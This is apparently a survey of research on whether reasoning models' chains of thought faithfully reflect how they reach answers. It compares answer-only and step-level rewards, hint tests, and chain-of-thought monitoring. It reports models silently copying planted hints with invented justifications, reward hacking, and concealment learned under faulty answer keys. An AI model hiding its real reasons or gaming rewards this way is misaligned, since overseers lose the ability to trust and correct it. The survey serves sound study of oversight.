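# Rewards beyond the correct answer, and models that tell misleading cues from valid ones, as routes to faithful reasoning

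## What an answer-only reward can and cannot see

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Writing these steps helps the model solve harder problems and lets auditors check them for bad logic or signs of misbehaviour. How useful such checks are depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. The internal process is hard to read directly, so researchers usually infer unfaithfulness from behaviour that contradicts the written reasoning, as Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*.

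Most reasoning models are trained with a reward that depends only on the final answer, so a model that solves the problem gets the same reward as one that copies a hint and makes up a derivation. Some researchers propose rewarding more than the answer, such as sound steps or an admission that a hint played a part. Others would train models to ignore the hint or to judge whether to trust it. Still others want to reward only the answer, because they expect that a model under pressure to write good-looking reasoning will learn to make its reasoning look good, whether or not it is faithful.

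### How a reward becomes an update

In this setting, reinforcement learning repeatedly has the model write several solutions to a problem, scores each one, and updates the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less so. The score is an outcome reward if it depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward instead scores the steps of the chain of thought.

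For years the number usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how people would rate an output. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models, replaced that network with a deterministic check: a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct, otherwise 0. It introduced the label RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for this. *F-GRPO* (2026) writes the reward for a sampled output $o_i$ as

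$$R_i = R_w + (R_c - R_w)\,\mathbb{I}[o_i \text{ is correct}],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Typically $R_c$ is 1 and $R_w$ is 0 or −1. Nothing about the chain of thought appears in the formula.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a well-known open reasoning model with an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward. The model receives the format reward for placing its reasoning between designated tags, regardless of what the reasoning contains. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use neural reward models to score outcomes or steps on reasoning tasks, because they had observed that such models invite reward hacking, in which the trained model finds outputs that score well without doing the task.

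The algorithm that turns these numbers into updates is often group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a separate value network to estimate how much reward the model should expect, so that an update can respond to the surprise and not to the raw score. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the expectation. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ outputs (64 in DeepSeekMath's own runs). Each output gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

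$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of an output, and a negative one lowers it. Two further terms limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy. If two of four samples are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With an outcome reward, every token in an output receives that output's advantage, so a false step in a solution that reaches the correct answer is reinforced as much as the valid steps around it.

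### Four right answers

Suppose a problem has the answer 42 and the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 42. The model samples four solutions that all end in 42. The first is a plain derivation. The second is a silent copy, in which the model takes the professor's number and invents a derivation to fit. The third is an open copy, in which the model writes that it relied on the professor. The fourth is a checked derivation, in which the model works the problem and then compares its result with the hint.

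All four samples score 1, so every difference from the mean is 0, and so is the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a silent group: the samples contain no contrast between right and wrong, so the prompt contributes no gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such prompts and samples others. With either method, the model learns nothing from the difference between the silent copy and the checked derivation.

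Now add a second reward of 0 or 1. The table shows three candidates, with the resulting advantage in brackets.

| Sample | Answer reward | Second reward: sound steps | Second reward: mentions the hint | Second reward: no hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain derivation | 1 | 1 (+1) | 0 (−1) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Silent copy | 1 | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1.73) |
| Open copy | 1 | 0 (−1) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.58) |
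| Checked derivation | 1 | 1 (+1) | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.58) |

Every version of the reward penalises the silent copy, where the response uses the hint without saying so, but the versions differ on the other responses. A reward for sound steps penalises the open copy, where the response says it used the hint, just as heavily. A reward for mentioning the hint also penalises the plain derivation, which didn't use the hint and so had no use of it to disclose. Only the reward in the last column singles out the silent copy, and applying it requires knowing whether the hint influenced the answer, which nobody can tell from the text.

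When all the answers in a group are right, the weight on the second reward cancels out. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows this for a combined reward $\delta R_{\text{answer}} + (1-\delta) R_{\text{second}}$, where the second term rewards diversity. The only variance left in such a group comes from the second term, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1-\delta$. Even a second reward with a tiny weight therefore determines the group's whole update, including when that reward is wrong. The table assumes a scorer who knows what each sample did, but a scorer who reads only the text may well grade the invented derivation as sound. The second rewards for sound steps are then 1, 1, 0, 1, and training discourages only the open copy.

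### What the outcome reward does respond to

Over a whole training run, an outcome reward does discourage copying through the prompts where the hint is wrong. On those prompts, responses that copy the hint score 0 and responses that derive the answer mostly score 1, so GRPO makes copying less likely. When the hint is correct, responses that copy it always score 1 while some that derive the answer fail, so GRPO makes copying more likely.

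How much an answer-only reward favors copying a hint depends on how often the hint is right. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models on arithmetic problems with an added line saying that a Stanford professor guessed some value, which is correct with probability 0.75, and rewards only the numerically correct answer. Always copying the guess earns an average reward of 0.75, so copying would lower the reward of a model that can derive the answer 90% of the time and raise that of a model that can derive it half the time. However reliable the hint is, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the professor, and the failure the experiment targets is using the hint without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

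When the hint is always right, models tend to leave out the derivation. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a comparison where the model receives the complete hint during training. Reward rose quickly, and at first the outputs shrank to a few tokens because the model could read the answer off the hint.

Copying is only one way for a model to earn the reward without sound reasoning. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) samples many solutions to mathematics and coding problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and has annotators check the intermediate steps. It then sorts the solutions into four groups by whether the process and the answer are sound: near ideal, near-miss, lucky guess and fully bad. An outcome reward gives a lucky guess the same high score as a near-ideal solution, and it gives a near-miss, where sound work ends in a slip, the same low score as a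 fully bad one. A chain of thought can also contain no reasoning at all. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) shows an example from a number puzzle in which the chain of thought only restates the task.

### The hint test

Researchers plant hints in prompts to find out how often models use them without saying so. Terms for such material vary. Here, a cue is anything in the prompt, other than the problem itself, that points towards or away from an answer, so these hints are cues.

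Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before today's reasoning models existed. They prompted language models to reason step by step on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, and added biasing features to the prompts. In some prompts, the correct options in the worked examples followed a positional pattern; in others, a supposed authority favoured one option. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically shifted the models' answers, and that the models' explanations did not mention them.

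Young applied a later form of the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, that is, models whose weights anyone can download, from nine families. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that names a different option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed and the new answer is the cued one.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

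That share is the disclosure rate. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every cue named one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The cues changed the answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs on average, depending on the model. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size. It also varied widely with the kind of cue.

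| What the cue claims | Switched answers | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, keywords plus panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
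| Someone got it from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A sixth cue, which reordered the options so that the target always came first, produced only 186 switches, and Young left it out of the comparison.

The last two columns classify the same cases by different methods. For the first, one language model judged whether the chain of thought depends on the hint to reach its answer. For the second, keyword rules counted any matching phrase, and a panel of three models voted on the rest. The overall disclosure rates are 69.7% and 82.6%, respectively. For the professor cue, the two methods differ by 43 points, because a model can write that a professor favours option B and then argue for B as if the remark had played no part. An absolute disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to classify the cases. The wording of the hints also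 matters. Anthropic's 2025 study, which used less explicit hints, reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young reports 74.8%.

Users may also never see what a model discloses in its chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in about 28.6% of the answers that followed.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

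*Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that hint tests in the literature plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. A model could pass all of them and still misreport its reasons on ordinary questions. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this by asking the same comparison in both directions, for instance whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, and then the reverse. One answer must be yes and the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 runs, where it could argue that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

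The study tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two directions, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions, and the lean explained the error. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs. The rates were much lower for reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the figures don't cover later ones. Rewording a question could also make a model recall different facts, but this can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of the flagged pairs the model kept its facts and changed only the argument.

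In their other experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues took correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and searched the reasoning for shortcuts, meaning steps that are plainly illogical and that the model itself labels illogical when asked in a fresh conversation. One problem asks for which $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for $n=1$, tried a single triple for $n=2$, which failed, and wrote that careful examination ruled out every $n \geq 2$. The answer, $n=1$, is right, so an outcome reward would give it full credit. When they resampled problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new attempts contained shortcuts, against a baseline of 18.8%. Whether such steps are unfaithful or merely bad reasoning is less certain than with the reversed questions,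 since a model may detect in review an error it missed while writing. The argument about training holds either way. They point out that current RLVR rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor putting the real reasoning into words, so they expect such shortcuts to persist by default.

### Five properties that come apart

Researchers have used "faithful" to mean several things, and improving one may leave the others unchanged. Suppose a model reads a patient's chart and a colleague's note that suggests pneumonia, then diagnoses pneumonia.

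The model's chain of thought is faithful if it credits the chest X-ray for the answer and the X-ray did determine the answer. Grounding is the degree to which the supplied evidence supports each step. For example, a step that cites a shadow on the left lung is grounded if the chart contains that shadow. Some papers also call grounding faithfulness, but a model can cite real findings to support a conclusion it took from the note.

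Dependence is how much changing or cutting the chain of thought changes the answer. If someone deletes the sentences about the X-ray and the model still says pneumonia, dependence is low. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran interventions of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models in that study could reach the right answer even when the reasoning stopped early or contained inserted errors.

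Disclosure means that the model writes that the colleague's note influenced it. Robustness depends only on the answer, and means that the model keeps the right diagnosis when the note suggests the wrong disease. The open copy in the example above has perfect disclosure but no robustness, since it would have followed a wrong hint. A model that ignores all notes is robust and has no influence from them to disclose, but it may still lean towards "yes" for reasons it never writes down.

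### A correct cue need not be a reliable one

Robustness covers only wrong cues, but in ordinary use people often give models good advice. How a model should respond to a cue depends on the difference between correct and reliable cues, which experiments tend to blur. A cue is correct if it points to the right answer to the question, and reliable if its source is right often enough to justify changing one's answer. A source that picks among four options at random gives a correct cue on a quarter of all questions, but its cues are never a reason to reconsider an answer.

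Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) put numbers on this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* Suppose a source names the right option with probability $r$ and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, hearing the source should multiply the odds on the named option by

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 25\%$ (chance), the factor is 1 and nothing should change. At 90% it is 27. Below chance it is less than 1, and the cue counts against the option it names. How reliable the source must be before the model should switch therefore depends on the model's own confidence. If the model gives 60% to its own answer and 20% to the option the source names, it should switch once $r$ exceeds 50%. If it gives 90% to its own answer and 5% to the other, it should switch only once $r$ exceeds about 86%.

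The small models in the study (2 to 4 billion parameters) did not come close to following this rule. Guo and colleagues attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog, and picked the option each hint named without regard to whether it was correct. In Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, the dog's opinion raised the log-odds of the named option by at least 2 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. When the prompt instead stated the source's accuracy, both models still moved towards the hint when that accuracy was 25%, and even when it was 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

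Most experiments on cues control whether a cue is correct but not how reliable its source is. Young's cues were all wrong. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that the same was true in the published evaluations of four methods of consistency training, which trains a model to answer the same with and without a cue. The paper improves on those evaluations by adding correct cues, but its typical cue is still a bare assertion, such as a user's belief that the answer is B, with no track record attached. A model that does not already know the answer has no way to tell the correct assertions from the wrong ones.

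*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) does the reverse. It describes the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, but makes every cue wrong. Gemma deferred to the wrong answer 1.3% of the time at the lowest stated reliability and 58.6% of the time at the highest. Each of those switches counts as an error under the answer key, but following a source described as right nine times in ten may have been sensible given the information in the prompt. The paper therefore claims only that the models respond to the stated number, not that they trust it too much.

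## The case for rewarding only the final answer

An outcome reward cannot detect unfaithful reasoning, because it gives the same score to a model that copies an answer without saying so and one that derives and checks it. Its defenders argue that faithful reasoning tends to develop without a separate reward, since a model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems, and rewarding correct answers therefore already favours real reasoning. They also argue that training does not push a model to make its chain of thought look good if nobody scores it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by about 40 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, sets out both arguments. It treats them as reasons to be cautious about scoring the reasoning but does not call for a ban.

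### Why hard problems favour real reasoning

The argument from difficulty rests on how information moves through a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and results from a later layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token and then reads it in at the bottom of the stack. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can carry out therefore has to pass through the text, which is why Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory. People can usually read this text because the model learned from human writing and tends to use words as people do.

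This does not guarantee faithfulness. Some of the reasoning must be in the text, but the incriminating part might not be, and a model could in principle use words with private meanings.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned a related intuition into a theorem about GRPO. They call a chain of thought correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose a share $p$ of the samples for a prompt have correct reasoning, that these reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and that samples with flawed reasoning reach it with probability $\beta$. If the group is large and the standard deviation of its rewards is $\sigma$, the average advantages are

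$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{correct reasoning}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{A} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

As long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, training on answers alone makes correct reasoning more likely. If $p = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the mean reward is 0.3 and $\sigma$ is about 0.46, so correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.31 and flawed reasoning about −0.44. But a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.53, the same as a correctly reasoned solution that reaches it.

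The theorem depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues assume that it is because pretraining gives models a sense of logic, but they concede that this can fail when a model's bias happens to produce the right answer. It also fails when the prompt contains a correct hint and copying the hint reaches the right answer as often as deriving it does. In that case $\alpha - \beta$ is zero, and the reward no longer favours the derivation. The theorem therefore supports answer-only training on problems that offer no shortcut, but we can conclude little from it about problems that do.

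Their experiments answer an earlier doubt about RLVR. Researchers usually measure problem-solving with Pass@K, the probability that at least one of $K$ sampled solutions has the right answer. For large $K$, models from before RLVR often match or beat the trained versions, which led some researchers to conclude that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K credits lucky guesses. Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if its reasoning is correct as well. If $D$ of $G$ samples meet both conditions, it equals

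$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RLVR on mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged every chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. On the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model caught up on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier sets and absent on a set with many physics problems.

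In their own training run, the share of right answers that came with correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward can do little to fix that reasoning, because nearly all the responses to those questions already earn it.

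CoT-Pass@K also does not measure faithfulness, because a judge will mark a valid derivation correct whether or not the derivation produced the answer.

### Does the answer come to depend on the reasoning?

In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested what produced a model's answers. They replaced its reasoning steps with random ones and, separately, added a wrong suggestion to the prompt ("I think the answer is…"). They then used a statistical test to determine whether each change lowered accuracy. The two yes-or-no results give four possible causal structures.

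| | Wrong suggestion lowers accuracy | Wrong suggestion has no significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Random steps lower accuracy** | Full connection | Causal chain |
| **Random steps have no significant effect** | Common cause | Isolation |

The ideal structure is a causal chain, in which the answer depends on the reasoning and not on a wrong suggestion. In a common-cause structure, the reasoning only explains an answer that the model reached some other way. On three-digit multiplication, random reasoning steps cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99% to 65.2%, while a wrong suggestion left it at 98.2%, so this case counts as a causal chain.

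Across mathematics and logic tasks, causal chains made up 30% of cases for ordinary language models and 63% for reasoning models. Training method mattered more than whether the model wrote a long chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with RLVR, reached the ideal causal chain on five of six tasks. Three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a method called distillation, reached it on three.

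Fu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using GRPO with an outcome reward. The number of tasks with a causal chain rose from one to four out of six, including all three logic tasks, although the training problems were all mathematical. The model also became less sensitive to irrelevant numbers added to mathematics problems, which reduced its accuracy by 39% before training and by about 17% afterwards.

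The details of that run suggest that training made the answers more robust to wrong suggestions overall, without making them depend more on the reasoning. Random steps already lowered accuracy significantly on all six tasks before training, and all three new causal chains appeared because the wrong suggestion stopped having a significant effect. Before training, random steps removed an average of 61.2% of the accuracy they could have removed. After training they removed 58.7%, so dependence on the reasoning fell slightly. On addition problems, however, the effect of the suggestion grew from 7.2% to 20.4%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* also reports, from other experiments, that answer-only training can raise accuracy without making the reasoning more causally important.

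DeepSeek-R1 adds a further complication because it writes a long stretch of thinking and then a tidier set of steps. Its answer depended on the tidier steps. When Fu and colleagues randomised the thinking and held those steps fixed, accuracy barely changed. The thinking may still have determined the answer indirectly, by shaping the steps, and this test cannot distinguish that from the model working out the answer in the steps themselves.

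### A chain of thought that nobody scores

The other argument is that a pure outcome reward shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that the chain of thought is much like the model's internal activations in this respect. It may therefore contain things that training would penalise in the final output, such as an intention to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in a task have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Using a reward model to score the whole response, including the reasoning, creates an incentive to leave such phrases out.

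In practice the separation is rarely complete. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people may also polish the reasoning. A length penalty can lead the model to leave steps out of its written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also worry that with enough outcome training the reasoning could drift away from readable English, since the reward doesn't discourage this.

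*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) provides the main evidence for this argument. Chua and Evans ran the hint test on MMLU questions and had a judge model count a cue as disclosed only if the tested model indicated that it would have answered differently without it. One model met this standard when it wrote, "considering that the professor chose D, I should probably go with D as well."

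Five of the seven types of cue were a Stanford professor's opinion, a long argument for one option, an answer planted in the model's own earlier turn, a worked example with a wrong label, and a user who asked "Are you sure?". The other two used a black or a white square, which marked the correct option in the worked examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question. The table gives disclosure rates for four of the seven.

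| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Planted earlier answer | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-R1, disclosed the professor cue 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. For the "Are you sure?" cue, all models had rates near zero. The reasoning models wrote two to five times as much as the non-reasoning models, so they might have mentioned more cues simply because they mentioned more of everything. Chua and Evans checked for this with a score that also penalises false claims of influence, and the reasoning models still scored higher. Asking the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors did not close the gap.

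Chua and Evans suggest that rewarding correct answers produces disclosure because weighing evidence in writing helps a model reach them. If a model writes down both that Stanford professors are usually experts and that the arguments for the professor's option look weak, it can compare the two.

They also tested the other half of the explanation, that reward models discourage disclosure. They collected pairs of responses in which the same reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question, but disclosed the cue in only one. GPT-4o then rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the non-disclosing response higher in 63% of pairs from Gemini and 71% from Qwen. A rater who does not know that the cue changed the answer may mistake an honest admission for confusion. Picking the shorter response also favoured non-disclosure,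 in 69% to 82% of cases depending on the model.

GPT-4o was only a stand-in, though, because the companies' real reward models are not public, and nobody trained a model on its ratings. The experiment shows a preference that could lower disclosure during training, and the difference between the models fits this explanation. But DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in more than whether a reward model read their reasoning, and R1's training included some reward modelling for harmlessness. A distilled version of Llama-70B, trained to imitate R1's outputs without any reinforcement learning for reasoning of its own, disclosed the professor cue 48% of the time, while the original almost never did. Disclosure may therefore partly be a style of writing that one model can learn from another.

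### Where the gains stopped

A model can disclose more than older models and still disclose little. Anthropic's study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

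Anthropic's researchers tested the argument from difficulty directly. They expected that training on harder tasks would make a model use its chain of thought more and so mention hints more often. They took an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained it with an outcome reward on challenging mathematics and coding problems. The rate at which it mentioned hints first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, then levelled off, getting no higher than 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA even with much more training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, concludes from this and Chua and Evans's result that outcome rewards avoid one source of unfaithfulness, but that more of the same training will not make the reasoning reliably faithful.

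Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar curve in two smaller models. They trained each for 800 steps with rewards only for accuracy and format, and measured monitorability, or how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the share of hint-influenced cases that a monitoring model flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag.

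| Training problems | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All domains together | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Monitorability depended heavily on the training data, and problems that ask the model to obey explicit constraints improved it most consistently. Better task performance did not reliably improve monitorability. As monitorability rose, attention to the prompt also increased, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. Attention is only a rough sign of influence, but this pattern does not support the idea that monitorability improved because the answer relied more on the reasoning. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that intervenes on the reasoning with counterfactual arguments, reports that reinforcement learning can lower faithfulness.

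Anthropic's last experiment is harder for defenders of answer-only rewards to reconcile with their position. The researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet in environments that rewarded a wrong answer and included a hint pointing to it. The reward depended only on the answer, as in ordinary outcome training, but the answer key was faulty. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the environments it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. On a question about what increases cancer risk, it would write a long argument for the wrong option, fish, without mentioning the hint.

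Nobody scored the reasoning in this experiment, so pressure from a chain-of-thought grader can't explain the invented arguments. A defender of rewarding only the final answer could reply that the model learned to write persuasive explanations in earlier training. If so, leaving the chain of thought unscored doesn't remove such a habit.

### Hard problems and hard cues

The defenders' better answer is that these hints were too easy. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions did not require a chain of thought. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it without writing anything down, so the argument from difficulty gives no basis for predicting whether the hint will appear in the text.

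METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests the prediction in cases where it does apply. METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with integer-answer mathematics problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and estimated how confidently the model could work out each one without a chain of thought. One clue was a software update note that gave the answer as the length of a sentence plus 4,002. The three kinds of hint METR had taken from Anthropic were trivial for every model tested.

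Among 21,272 runs in which the clue did require a chain of thought, METR found three where the output plausibly neither showed the steps of decoding the clue nor mentioned using it. This standard is looser than disclosure because a run can pass by showing the steps, even if it gives a false account of where they came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", output that attributes the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream and then adds 7 would pass. The models did not reliably disclose that they had used a clue, even when it was complex. METR had also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues at all, which could have made them more likely to disclose this.

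For monitoring, the looser standard may be enough. METR gave a second model the problem and the chain of thought, without the clue, and asked whether the solver had worked the problem out honestly. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial and the solver often failed to mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a related objection to the hint test. It argues that failing to mention a hint is weak evidence about the faithfulness of the whole chain of thought, because no step-by-step account can report everything a network computes.

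METR's result also clears up an ambiguity in the argument from difficulty, because a hard problem and a hard cue have opposite effects. Anthropic found lower disclosure on harder questions, and Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones. They suggest that a model which can't derive the answer falls back on the hint without saying so. When the problem is hard and the cue is easy, copying is more attractive and easy to do silently. The model has to show its work in the text only when the cue itself takes work to use. Training on hard problems did not help either. The smaller of Xiong's two models reached an average monitorability of 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, perhaps because it rarely solved the hard ones and so had few right answers to learn from.

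More recent models show the same split between easy and hard cues. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could usually answer without help. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it would have chosen that option anyway. The excess was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote the calculation out. The excess was small partly because the models seldom followed these hints, which may mean that they could not decode them or did not try.

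How hard a cue is depends on the model. Without a chain of thought, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplications that most of the other models could not, so fewer tasks force them to write out their reasoning. Yet in Dhoot's wider set of decoding tasks, no model concealed its use of the hint in more than 30% of cases, even when it could decode the hint without writing out the steps. He suspects that this openness is a habit from training and warns that it could disappear if developers optimised models against the monitors that read their reasoning.

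## The case for scoring the steps of the reasoning

Supporters of process rewards call a right answer reached by unsound steps a false positive. They argue that outcome rewards reinforce such solutions, so the model learns methods that will fail on other problems.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives an example from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with an outcome reward. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. Six rounds take the point to (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still correct because any two rounds return a point to where it was, but the model's reasoning did not use this fact. With seven rounds, the same method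 would have given (7, −1) instead of the correct (7, 3).

Scoring steps predates today's reasoning models. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that feedback on answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, but that getting sound steps required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. This model picked right solutions out of many samples more reliably than a reward model trained on final answers. Human labels are expensive, so most newer methods use a language model to score the steps.

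### Rubrics against miracle steps

The Miracle Steps paper studied how false positives arise, using 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks and four solutions to each, sampled from the outcome-trained Qwen model. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the solutions and sorted the false positives into six types.

| Type | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0 | 34 |
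| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a rule | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Gets lost, then writes the correct result without deriving it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that cannot affect the answer, such as a wrong sign before taking an absolute value | 15 |

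Miracle Steps seem to come from remembered answers. When the researchers made the model answer without any steps, the right answer was among its 64 most probable ones for 83% of the problems that had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other false positives. They caution that this is only a correlation.

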